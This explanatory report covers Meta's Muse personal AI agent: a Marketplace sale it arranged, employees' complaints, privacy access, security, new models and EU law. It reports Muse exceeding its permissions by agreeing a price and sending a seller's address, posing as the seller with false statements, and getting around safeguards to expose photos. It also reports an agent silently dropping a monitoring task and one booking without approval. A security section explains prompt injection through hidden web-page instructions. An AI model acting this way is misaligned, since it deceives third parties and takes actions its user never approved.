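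The Guardian spoke to both Robb and the buyer, a man it called Usman. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026) summarises the Guardian's report. On a Saturday, apparently 26 September, Usman asked whether the keyboard was still available and immediately got a yes. Muse agreed a price with him and sent him Robb's address, and that evening Usman went there with his wife and daughter to collect the keyboard. Robb says he knew nothing about this.

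Muse told Robb the rest late that night. *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) describes a screenshot of the message, which puts Usman's arrival at about 9:15. At 9:27 Muse wrote to him from Robb's account, "Yep I'm here!" Nobody came down, and at 9:38 Usman left and gave Robb a negative rating. Still writing as Robb, Muse then sent Usman an apology saying that Robb had been tied up.

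Robb had given Muse more authority than he realised. When he asked it to handle his Marketplace messages, it offered him "Allow One Time" or "Allow Always". He chose the second, expecting that Muse would still ask before it accepted an offer. He had also entered his address as the pickup location. Muse then agreed a price and invited someone to his building without asking him. Sentinel asks the user about sensitive actions but allows those the user has already authorised, so it presumably treated the deal as a reply Robb had already authorised.

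Neither option suited the job. "Allow One Time" would presumably require a seller to approve every "yes, it's still available", while "Allow Always" covered the whole sale. Most sellers would want Muse to answer questions about the keyboard on its own but check with them before accepting a price or giving out an address. Robb says Meta told him it would make the choice clearer.

David Singleton of the Muse team replied publicly that he had contacted Robb to investigate. He added that in similar earlier cases, Meta had consistently found that Muse was following direct instructions and had asked for permission correctly. Meta had therefore already looked into several similar complaints less than three weeks after the launch. If users keep granting permissions they misunderstand, the way Muse asks is at least partly at fault.

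*This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) reported on 28 September that it was unclear whether Muse had overstepped its permissions. Three weeks later, the Associated Press report *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) gave "always allow" as the cause, based on what Robb had since learned. Muse, however, told Robb that it had wrongly combined the pickup location with his separate approval of automatic replies, and wrote, "I never asked for consent." This contradicts Meta's reading that the permission covered the address, but Muse's explanation is the weaker evidence because a language model's account of its own behaviour is unreliable.

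No permission setting explains the false statements. Robb had never told Muse that he was at home, and he hadn't been "tied up".

Some of the story rests on Robb's word alone:

| Claim | Support beyond Robb's word |
|---|---|
| Muse gave Usman the address and told him Robb was there | Usman's account, and messages that the Guardian reviewed |
| Muse didn't ask Robb about the sale until Usman had arrived | None; Singleton said that Muse had asked properly in earlier cases |
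| Muse suggested a price $100 below Robb's minimum for another item | Meta acknowledged the error to the Associated Press |
| Muse gave the address to five friends after Robb told it to stop | None |

EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) reports that the Guardian reviewed the messages. The claim about the five friends Robb had asked to test the agent would be the most worrying, if accurate. It would mean that a plain instruction failed to override a standing permission, much as Summer Yue's instruction to ask first failed to restrain her OpenClaw agent.

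Usman had not agreed to any of this, and told the Guardian he thought he was writing to Robb the whole time. Robb had assumed Meta would label the agent's messages, since it owns both Marketplace and Muse, and Meta AI makes it obvious when people are talking to a chatbot. "It's almost imitating me," he said of Muse. With a label, Usman would have known that "I'm here" came from software, and he might have phoned before bringing his family across town.

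Robb has since disconnected Muse from most of his apps, though he told the Associated Press that he might turn it back on once Meta improves it.

### What Meta's employees reported

Meta's staff ran into problems before the public did. Katie Paul of Reuters first reported them on launch day, based on internal posts she had seen. In one case, an employee asked an agent to identify the toys in pictures from a child's birthday party, and the agent got around safeguards and exposed someone's personal iCloud photos. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, complained that Muse kept logging him out, sometimes several times within a few minutes.

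Another employee asked Muse to watch for tickets and other things that sell out quickly. It stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes and ignored some errors without mentioning them. This is worse than a refusal, because people who think Muse is watching for tickets won't watch for them themselves.

Some of the posts were very positive. One employee wrote that Muse had become "the third participant" in a three-week honeymoon in Indonesia because it was so useful for arranging the trip.

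Vishal Shah, Meta's vice-president of AI products, told Paul that the company had delayed the release in April to make Muse more secure. He said the extra work had brought it up to "the minimum bar" for putting it into people's hands. Five months later, in the week of the launch, employees were still posting about failures. Meta didn't respond to Paul's questions about the individual posts.

Paul also reported that major technical and security incidents inside Meta had risen 40% in a year because of a surge in AI-written code and problems with agents. That figure covers the whole company, so it is better evidence of the conditions in which engineers were preparing Muse than of Muse's quality.

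The posts continued after the launch. Paul (2026), in *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*, reviewed more than two dozen from the following ten weeks. Employees described messages about childcare they hadn't requested, orders they hadn't placed and bank balances that weren't theirs. One man was getting weather and tide information for fishing when Muse also sent him the balances of two bank accounts. He wrote that he had never discussed banking with Muse and was afraid it was sending him someone else's information.

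Exposing one user's data to another would be a grave failure, since Meta gives every user a separate machine to keep their data apart. *An extreme privacy violation* (Constantin, 2026) reports a less alarming explanation, which a member of Meta Superintelligence Labs gave to colleagues in early November. Built-in prompts push Muse to contact users between sessions, and it appeared to be making up messages in response. These tended to be about "the most uncomfortable topics", such as money and security.

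*This seems like an extreme privacy violation* (Ma, 2026) describes the messages as confirmed hallucinations, or things an AI makes up, but the confirmation comes from Meta. Paul could not establish whether the balances were real. Meta's spokesman, Daniel Roberts, told her only that "many" of the apparent mix-ups were hallucinations, which Meta had already dealt with. Only Meta can settle the matter, by checking whether the balances match another user's data. Even an invented balance can do harm if someone uses it to decide what they can afford.

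One employee said that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. Hallucination is a poor explanation for this too. If the booking was real, either the approval rule for purchases failed or, as in Robb's case, an earlier permission covered more than the employee thought.

Two dozen posts can't show how often Muse goes wrong. Many came from a group for collecting complaints, and Meta says its employees use different versions of Muse than the public does. Roberts called the examples "isolated incidents". But in tests with outside experts, Paul found that at least one of the problems could affect other people.

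### Private messages on phones and Macs

An employee had been surprised when Muse reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal, which she had not connected to Muse. Signal uses end-to-end encryption, so only the devices of the people in a conversation can read it. Paul worked with staff at Signal and the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI's effects on society, to see whether Muse could read such messages elsewhere. It could on an Android phone and on a Mac, but not on an iPhone.

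Signal's encryption still worked. But the app has to decrypt a message to show it to the user, and any software that can read the phone's notifications or the computer's screen can then read the message too. Muse had those permissions from its initial setup. People who grant them may not realise that they have also given Muse access to apps they never chose to connect.

Meta answered that Android users must opt in before any app can read their notifications, and that Mac users must confirm the equivalent permissions more than once. A colleague of the woman who complained had found the Android permission switched on by default. The difference between employees' versions and the public one might explain this, or he may have approved the permission during setup and forgotten.

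The tests may also help explain Jason Aten's complaint that Muse had read his Messages on a Mac. Andy Stone, another Meta spokesman, said users would have to enable both Full Disk Access, an Apple permission, and a Messages connector. Aten said he had enabled neither. In Paul's tests, Muse instead used the permissions for accessibility and screenshots, which Apple offers to help people with disabilities operate their computers. Stone may therefore have described the official connection correctly, and Aten may also have been right that Muse read his messages without it. Apple changed macOS in the week of Paul's report to give people more control over how agents use their data.

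### Security flaws and prompt injection

None of the incidents above involved an attacker. *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) reports that shortly before the launch, Meta's engineers rushed to fix several security flaws, at least one of which could have let a Muse user reach sensitive internal databases. It adds that outside researchers have found several other security issues since.

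Koebler acknowledges that a push of this kind is not unusual before a major launch. An anonymous source at Meta criticized the work as "half-baked protections" that the company had rushed out to keep the launch date, and said many senior engineers thought a massive data breach was inevitable. An internal post by three Meta executives confirms the rush. The work began on 27 August, less than two weeks before the launch, and continued for several weeks. The post doesn't support the prediction of a breach, and one unnamed person's account of colleagues' opinions is thin evidence for it.

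Meta reserves the top payment in its bug bounty programme for flaws that let someone break out of a user's virtual machine. On its bounty page, Meta says this is because a Muse agent holds its user's most sensitive data and can act for them.

The same combination makes prompt injection more serious for Muse than for a chatbot. A language model receives both its user's request and the contents of a web page as text, and it cannot always tell which words are instructions from its user. If a recipe page had a hidden line telling any AI that the cake needs forty eggs, a chatbot might only give its user the wrong recipe, but an agent with a grocery account might put forty eggs in the basket.

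The eggs are harmless, and a user who checks the order will remove them. An injection could do more damage if the agent has read its user's email and can send messages, because it could make the agent send private information to an attacker. Each connector therefore makes Muse more useful but also increases the damage a successful injection can do.

Removing one of these abilities helps. An agent that can read private email but can't send anything out has no way to leak it, though it also can't reply. Meta lets users grant permission to read and permission to send separately.

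Robb's case suggests a simpler danger. Usman was buying a keyboard, and Muse gave him the address without being tricked. A thief pretending to want the keyboard would have got the address too.

### Meta's promises on advertising, training and staff access

Meta promises not to share users' Muse conversations, or the data on their virtual machines, with its advertising systems. The promise is specific and covers most of what people would worry about, but it doesn't cover what others learn when Muse acts. If Muse orders running shoes, the shop has a record of the sale, and many online shops send Meta data about purchases to measure how well their ads work. The buyer could then see ads for running socks on Instagram even though Meta had kept its promise. Users also can't check the promise, because it concerns what happens to data inside Meta.

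Meta uses people's interactions with Muse to train its models unless they opt out. Its launch announcement doesn't define "interactions", so users can't tell from it whether the word includes an email that Muse read during a task. Opting out before connecting an account is safer than doing so later, because developers can't easily remove one person's data from a model they have already trained.

Veronica Rivera, who works on cybersecurity and privacy at Georgia Tech, told Grantham-Philips that an agent reading someone's inbox also reads what friends and family have sent, "even if they never explicitly agreed to that". Someone who writes to a Muse user about an illness has no setting to stop the agent from reading the message and may not know that the agent exists.

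Meta limits its staff's access to users' data through policy, and the company decides when running or securing the service requires that access. Many email services work on similar terms, and a well-enforced policy does protect users. But Meta can change the policy, an employee can break it, and a court can order the company to hand over data it can read.

People outside Meta may also see some of a user's private information. Pearl (2026) reported in *Meta’s Muse AI Agents Sometimes Tagged in Human Contractors* that Meta had tested a "human concierge", a contractor who made phone calls for Muse users. To book a dentist's appointment, the contractor would need at least the patient's name and perhaps the reason for the visit. Users who think only software will handle their requests might word them differently if they knew a contractor could see them.

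### Experts' objections and Muse Confidential VM

Some experts object to Meta in particular. Tate Jarrow, a cybersecurity consultant quoted in ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026), would not trust the company with this much access and control because of its record on user data. Techlicious, a consumer technology site, lists the main events in that record. In 2011 the company, then called Facebook, settled US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charges that it had told people they could keep information private and then repeatedly allowed it to become public. The FTC fined it $5 billion in 2019 for breaking the resulting order and accused it in 2023 of breaking the order again.

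This record is a good reason to trust technical limits more than promises, because the original charges were about a broken privacy promise. It doesn't show that Meta is misusing Muse's data.

Other objections would apply to a personal agent from any company. Patrick Wardle, co-founder of a Mac security nonprofit, advises people not to install Muse. He argues that the access it needs could let malware or an attacker already on the computer hijack the owner's "digital life". Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, is more concerned that withdrawing an agent's access doesn't take back what it has already seen. An agent with access to a credit card account can take in the whole transaction history within seconds. Muse lets users delete their message history and other information, which reduces this problem but doesn't retrieve details that Muse has already sent to a shop or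 a stranger.

Rivera compares using an agent to giving someone "your keys and a to-do list", where the risk depends on which keys you give. This is the most practical objection because it allows for cautious use. For example, someone could let Muse compare hotels on public websites without connecting any accounts, and would lose only the help that depends on personal data.

Some companies have decided for their customers whether to allow agents. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, said the bank won't let agents access customers' accounts and act for them, Ma reports. A bank faces more risk than most companies because it may have to handle the dispute when a customer says their agent made a payment without being asked.

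Zuckerberg answers these worries by pointing to Muse's design, especially the secure store that keeps passwords and card numbers from the agent. Shah told Paul that Meta had designed every part of the system to be as safe as possible, but that nobody could promise there would be no mistakes. Zuckerberg has also cited these protections when rejecting calls for safety standards across the AI industry. He argues that companies already have reasons to make safe products, because they need people's trust and want to avoid legal trouble. Meta's terms weaken the legal part of this argument, since they hold users responsible for what their agents do.

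Meta's strongest reply to people who distrust it is Muse Confidential VM. This version would encrypt the whole virtual machine, including conversations, with a key that only the user holds, so even Meta couldn't read the contents. At the launch on 8 September, Meta promised it for "later this year", but the company did not appear to have released it by early December.

Its value will depend on details that outside experts will need to examine. Muse works while its user is asleep, so the machine must be able to use the encrypted data without the user there to unlock it. Meta will have to show that its staff can't access the data during that time. Meta must also protect whatever Muse sends to the language model, which runs elsewhere. Zuckerberg has said the higher standard is for "those who want it", which suggests everyone else will continue to rely on Meta's policy.

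Encryption also would not prevent Muse from making mistakes. The agent has to read its user's data to be useful, so it could still have given Robb's address to Usman on Muse Confidential VM.

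## The spread of Muse to small businesses, new models and Europe

On 29 September, the day after news sites reported on Matt Robb's keyboard sale, Meta offered Muse to small businesses. Over the next ten weeks, it released more capable models and made Muse available in the European Union, where the law gives people some protections that most Americans lack.

### Muse for Small Business

Muse for Small Business is the ordinary Muse agent with extra connectors and skills for running a company. *Meta gives small businesses an AI agent that knows their work* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that owners can connect their Facebook Pages, Meta advertising account and Instagram professional account statistics. These connections give Muse information about what the business sells, how it presents itself and what customers ask about.

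The outside services include Shopify for online shops, QuickBooks for accounting and Canva for design. *Meta Muse for Small Business Automates Operations* (Foroudian, 2026) lists over a dozen, including Klaviyo for marketing emails and Asana for managing projects. Owners can ask for a single task, such as a check for unusual expenses, or set a broad goal such as "find new customers". If a service has no connector, owners can add a custom one.

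Meta charges nothing extra for the business version, which has the same free tier and subscriptions as the personal one. Pogorelec lists the United States and Canada as the countries where Muse was available at the time, and tbreak adds Mexico. It also reports that new users must enter a payment card even for the free tier, because heavy use can move them onto a paid plan.

*Meta launches Muse AI for SMBs* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Wang said plumbers, grocers and farmers were already using Muse in their businesses. This is plausible, since a plumber who works alone also has to do the books, but Wang gave no numbers.

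Suppose a woman in Vermont sells candles online. The business and its figures are invented, but the tasks are ones that Meta advertises.

1. She connects her Shopify shop, her QuickBooks accounts and her Meta advertising account. For now, she lets Muse read them but not change anything.
2. Her sales rose from $11,000 in August to $12,000 in September, yet she earned less. She asks Muse why.
3. Muse finds that her spending on advertisements rose from $900 to $2,100. It also notices that a software company charged her twice.
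4. Muse compares the two advertisements she ran in September. One for gift boxes cost $600 and brought in $3,000 of sales. One for discounted candles cost $1,500 and brought in $2,000. She keeps 40 cents of each dollar after paying for materials and postage, so the first advertisement made her $600 and the second lost her $700.
5. Muse drafts an email asking for a refund of the double charge. It also drafts a new gift-box campaign from her Canva templates, with a budget of $1,000.
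6. She approves the email, cuts the budget to $700 and gives Muse permission to start the campaign. Two weeks later, Muse reports the results.

The fourth step is the most useful to her, and also the one where a mistake could most easily go unnoticed. Meta promises that Muse will not publish, send or spend anything without the owner's approval, but Sentinel has nothing to hold back when Muse only gives advice. If Muse swapped the two sets of sales figures, she might stop the advertisement that was making money. She can guard against this by checking a few orders in Shopify.

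Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising, so it benefits when Muse recommends a bigger campaign. There is no evidence that this incentive affects Muse's advice. But the figures for sales per advertisement come partly from Meta's own advertising account, and may include customers who would have bought anyway. Owners therefore have particular reason to check suggestions to spend more.

Robb's experience also shows the risk of broad approvals. If Muse can answer every customer without asking the shopkeeper first, it could promise someone a refund.

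### The Meta Enterprise Platform and the Business Agent

Meta launched or expanded other AI products for companies in 2026, and their names are easy to confuse. On 28 September, the day before Muse for Small Business, Meta (2026) announced the Meta Enterprise Platform "to help businesses use AI to grow". It said Chirantan "CJ" Desai, a former president of ServiceNow, would join as chief enterprise platform officer. ServiceNow sells software to large organisations, so Meta presumably wants customers of that size.

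The platform is a new line of business with its own head, whereas Muse for Small Business adds functions to an app the candle maker may already have on her phone. She can set it up in an evening. A company with 5,000 employees would need much more, such as central control over which staff may connect which accounts, and a record of what all their agents have done.

The Meta Business Agent talks to a company's customers, while Muse works for the company's owner. WhatsApp Business says more than a million businesses already use the Business Agent on WhatsApp and Messenger. If a customer asks at midnight whether a candle contains beeswax, the Business Agent can reply. Muse would help the owner find out whether beeswax candles are selling.

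### Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full

On 12 October, Meta introduced two larger models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which it had trained at its Prometheus data centre. Developers could use Muse Wonder immediately through Meta's API. Subscribers to Muse Code, Meta's product for programmers, could use both models.

Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes two abilities that matter for a personal agent. One, which the company calls Active Memory, lets the model carry details about a person from one conversation to the next and use them when they become relevant. If a woman mentions in September that her father uses a wheelchair and asks in November for a restaurant for his birthday, the model should look for one without steps. Muse could already remember things at launch, so Wonder would improve an existing ability.

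Active Focus means the model keeps working when a job becomes difficult. It tries another approach, recovers from errors and asks for clarification when needed. This would have helped the Meta employee whose agent stopped refreshing a ticket page after about 15 minutes.

Persistence can also do harm, because an agent that has learned to look for a way round obstacles may get round a safeguard. Another employee's agent had already done so when it exposed somebody's private photos. Meta says Muse Wonder checks with the user before important actions. Its model card, which describes the model's abilities and risks, still recommends that a person confirm anything irreversible, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf*. In the card, Meta also acknowledges errors in multi-step reasoning, a serious weakness in a model for agents.

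Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* says the company trained the models not to share private information without permission. This training might not have helped Robb, because a model could have taken his "Allow Always" as permission to send the address.

Meta also could not rule out that the models' general abilities would bring them to its high-risk threshold for chemical and biological misuse if they had no safeguards. It released them with safeguards that it judged sufficient to reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

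### How Meta tested the new models

Meta published 14 results comparing its two models with three rivals. According to *Meta, Muse Wonder 출시* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for AI developers, the Muse Wonder models took first place in seven and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in six. This is roughly a draw, though Meta chose which tests to include.

Several of the tests resemble parts of an agent's job:

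| Test | What the model has to do | Muse Wonder result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Marathon | Keep working on a long software project | 57.5 in Meta's results, 53.1 on the test's own leaderboard |
| MemoryBench | Remember information over a long period | 85.6 |
| FocusBench | Persist while its surroundings change | Meta uses it to measure Active Focus |
| Legal Agent Benchmark | Produce legal work from source documents, following detailed instructions | Part of Meta's tests of expert knowledge |

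The SWE-Marathon scores vary depending on who runs the test. On the official leaderboard, Muse Wonder Full was still first, but only 1.8 points ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5. MemoryBench is Meta's internal test, so outsiders can't easily check the result. That result would matter most to Muse's users, since few of them want their agent to complete a software project.

In a more unusual experiment, Meta gave Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder Full two sets of tasks, one similar to those it had concentrated on late in training and one it hadn't targeted. It then varied how long the models could reason and plotted their scores on one set against the other. Both models improved on the unfamiliar tasks when they had longer to reason. But Muse Wonder Full did better on them than its scores on the familiar tasks would predict, based on how Muse Spark 1.3's scores on the two sets were related.

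This is encouraging for Muse, because people will ask a personal agent for combinations of things that nobody at Meta thought of. But Meta chose both sets of tasks, and a different selection might have produced a smaller gap.

Muse Wonder Full, which requires a Muse Code subscription of at least $50 a month, took most of the first places. The ordinary Muse Wonder beat all three rivals on only four of the 14 tests. When Meta promised Muse Wonder to users of the agent, it didn't mention the Full version, so the best scores may come from a model that the agent won't use.

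### What the independent scores mean for an agent

Artificial Analysis combines many tests into an Intelligence Index. In *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36...* (November 2026), the firm gave 44 points to the ordinary Muse Wonder and 36 to Muse Ember, a low-cost model that Meta had added by 9 November. The firm's *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* (November 2026) gave Anthropic's model 65. In October, Meta's own table had put Muse Wonder Full at 56 on an Artificial Analysis index, two points behind Opus 5.5.

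The large gap between 44 and 65 is good evidence that Fable 5.2 is the stronger general model, and it will probably make fewer errors on complicated jobs. But the index measures models, and an agent also needs connectors, permissions and a memory of its user. Even a model that scores 65 can't book a table without access to the restaurant's booking system.

The index also leaves out some of the failures that have mattered most to Muse's users. A more intelligent model might have negotiated a better price for Robb's keyboard but still agreed to it without asking him. A more useful test of a personal agent would count how often it finishes ordinary errands correctly, acts without permission, and bothers its user for no good reason.

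Cost may matter more to Meta than the top score. Muse Ember cost about a fiftieth as much per task as Muse Wonder. A sensible way to achieve the savings Zuckerberg expects would be to give simple errands to a cheap model and keep the expensive one for hard problems.

### The model that runs Muse

Muse Spark 1.3 ran the agent at its September launch, according to eesel AI's *What is Meta Muse?*. In October, Meta said Muse Wonder would "soon power experiences" in the agent, starting with subscribers. Wonder would also make artifacts, such as documents or small apps, and handle work that required more intelligence. Meta planned to use Wonder later to develop specialised models for everyone. In early December, Muse Spark was the only model Meta named as running the agent, at least in Europe.

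GeekRadar's *Meta’s Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls* (2026) points out that Meta's EU announcement, eight weeks later, still named Muse Spark without a version number. Some subscribers may have had Muse Wonder by then. People trying Muse for free are probably using a version of Muse Spark, so Wonder's test results probably don't describe the agent on their phones.

### Muse in the European Union

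Meta opened Muse to adults across the EU on 7 December, two weeks after Britain and three months after the United States. *Meta Launches Its Muse AI Agent Across the EU* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Europeans can use Muse on iPhones, Android phones and the web, and chat with it in WhatsApp. Muse can build trackers, itineraries and dashboards. Meta's example tasks include booking a ski weekend in the French Alps and finding gifts from Berlin's Christmas markets.

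The European version works much like the American one. The differences that Meta and the press have described mostly concern shops and data.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum age | 18 | 18 |
| Price | Free, or $20 or $100 a month | Free, with paid plans; no list of prices by country in the announcement |
| Partners | Walmart, OpenTable, Ticketmaster and others | Global services and local partners that Meta didn't name |
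| Use of interactions for training | On, unless the user opts out | On, unless the user opts out |
| Private messages in training | Not mentioned in the launch announcement | Excluded |
| Smart glasses | Promised | Promised for the coming months |

The unnamed partners matter most to shoppers. A connector for a British supermarket does not help a family in Lisbon. Until Meta publishes a list for each country, shoppers will have to open the app to see which shops it supports. Muse can still try to use other shops' websites in its browser, and Meta says it is working with local brands to make those sites easier for the agent to use.

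Meta told Europeans that they could decide whether their interactions help to train its models. GeekRadar found in Meta's help pages that this use is on by default. People can turn it off under "Data controls", which also keeps their earlier interactions out of future development, but not out of models that Meta has already trained.

More reassuringly, Meta says it doesn't develop its models with interactions that contain emails or Instagram direct messages, a point the American launch announcement had left unclear. It's still unclear whether the exclusion covers other private data, such as a calendar entry for a hospital appointment.

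### European privacy law

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), requires a company to have a legal ground for every use of personal data. One ground is consent, which people have to give actively. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a box ticked in advance doesn't count as consent, so a training switch that is on by default can hardly count either. Meta is presumably relying on another ground, "legitimate interests", which lets a company use people's data without their consent if it has a good reason that their rights don't outweigh. People can object to this use.

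Regulators had had little time to examine the European launch by 8 December, so the best guide to their likely response is how they treated Meta's earlier plans. Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises Meta because the company's European headquarters are in Dublin. In 2024 the commission asked Meta to pause a plan to train its AI on Europeans' public posts, and Meta did. The company then gave people clearer notices and an easier way to object. In May 2025 the commission let the training begin but kept monitoring the company, and a court in Cologne refused to block the training.

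Meta may hope that the same reasoning will cover Muse, but the people in that case had chosen to publish their posts, whereas someone might tell Muse about a divorce or a debt and expect it to stay private. The GDPR also sets stricter conditions for health data, which legitimate interests alone do not meet. Meta would therefore find it much harder to justify using a conversation about arranging chemotherapy around work than a public holiday photo.

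### Rules for large platforms and AI agents

The EU's Digital Markets Act puts extra duties on very large technology companies. Meta may not combine personal data from Instagram, Facebook, WhatsApp or Messenger with data from its other services unless users have a real choice and consent. The rule affects one of Meta's examples for the European launch, in which Muse finds clothes in Milan that the user has saved in Instagram videos. Meta has a reasonable case that users consented if they connect Instagram after reading a clear explanation, and a weaker one if Muse uses the videos without that step. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million under this rule for making users choose between paying and letting it combine their data for advertising.

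The Commission has also objected to how Meta treats rival assistants on WhatsApp. It opened an antitrust investigation in December 2025, after Meta changed its terms to keep other companies' general-purpose AI assistants off the service. In February 2026 it announced its preliminary view that Meta had broken competition rules. The case began before Muse existed, but Muse makes it more important. If Europeans can message Meta's agent in WhatsApp but can't message a competitor's on similar terms, that access may be both Meta's most useful advantage in Europe and its biggest legal problem there.

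The AI Act addresses the kind of confusion that Usman, the keyboard buyer, had when he thought he was writing to Robb. It requires companies whose AI systems interact directly with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is already obvious. This rule was due to apply from August 2026. A buyer in Berlin could make the same mistake as Usman if Muse wrote from a seller's account without a label. An agent that has negotiated the price itself is hard to see as only a tool for sending the seller's own messages, like an automatic holiday reply, though Meta might argue that Muse is one.

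European consumer law reduces the cost of some mistakes. People who buy goods online from a business generally have 14 days after delivery to cancel the purchase without giving a reason, though they may have to pay for return postage. A mother in Dublin could return a dinosaur costume in the wrong size. The right doesn't cover flights, hotel rooms for fixed dates or concert tickets, so she would still need to check the dates of a ski weekend in the Alps before letting Muse pay.
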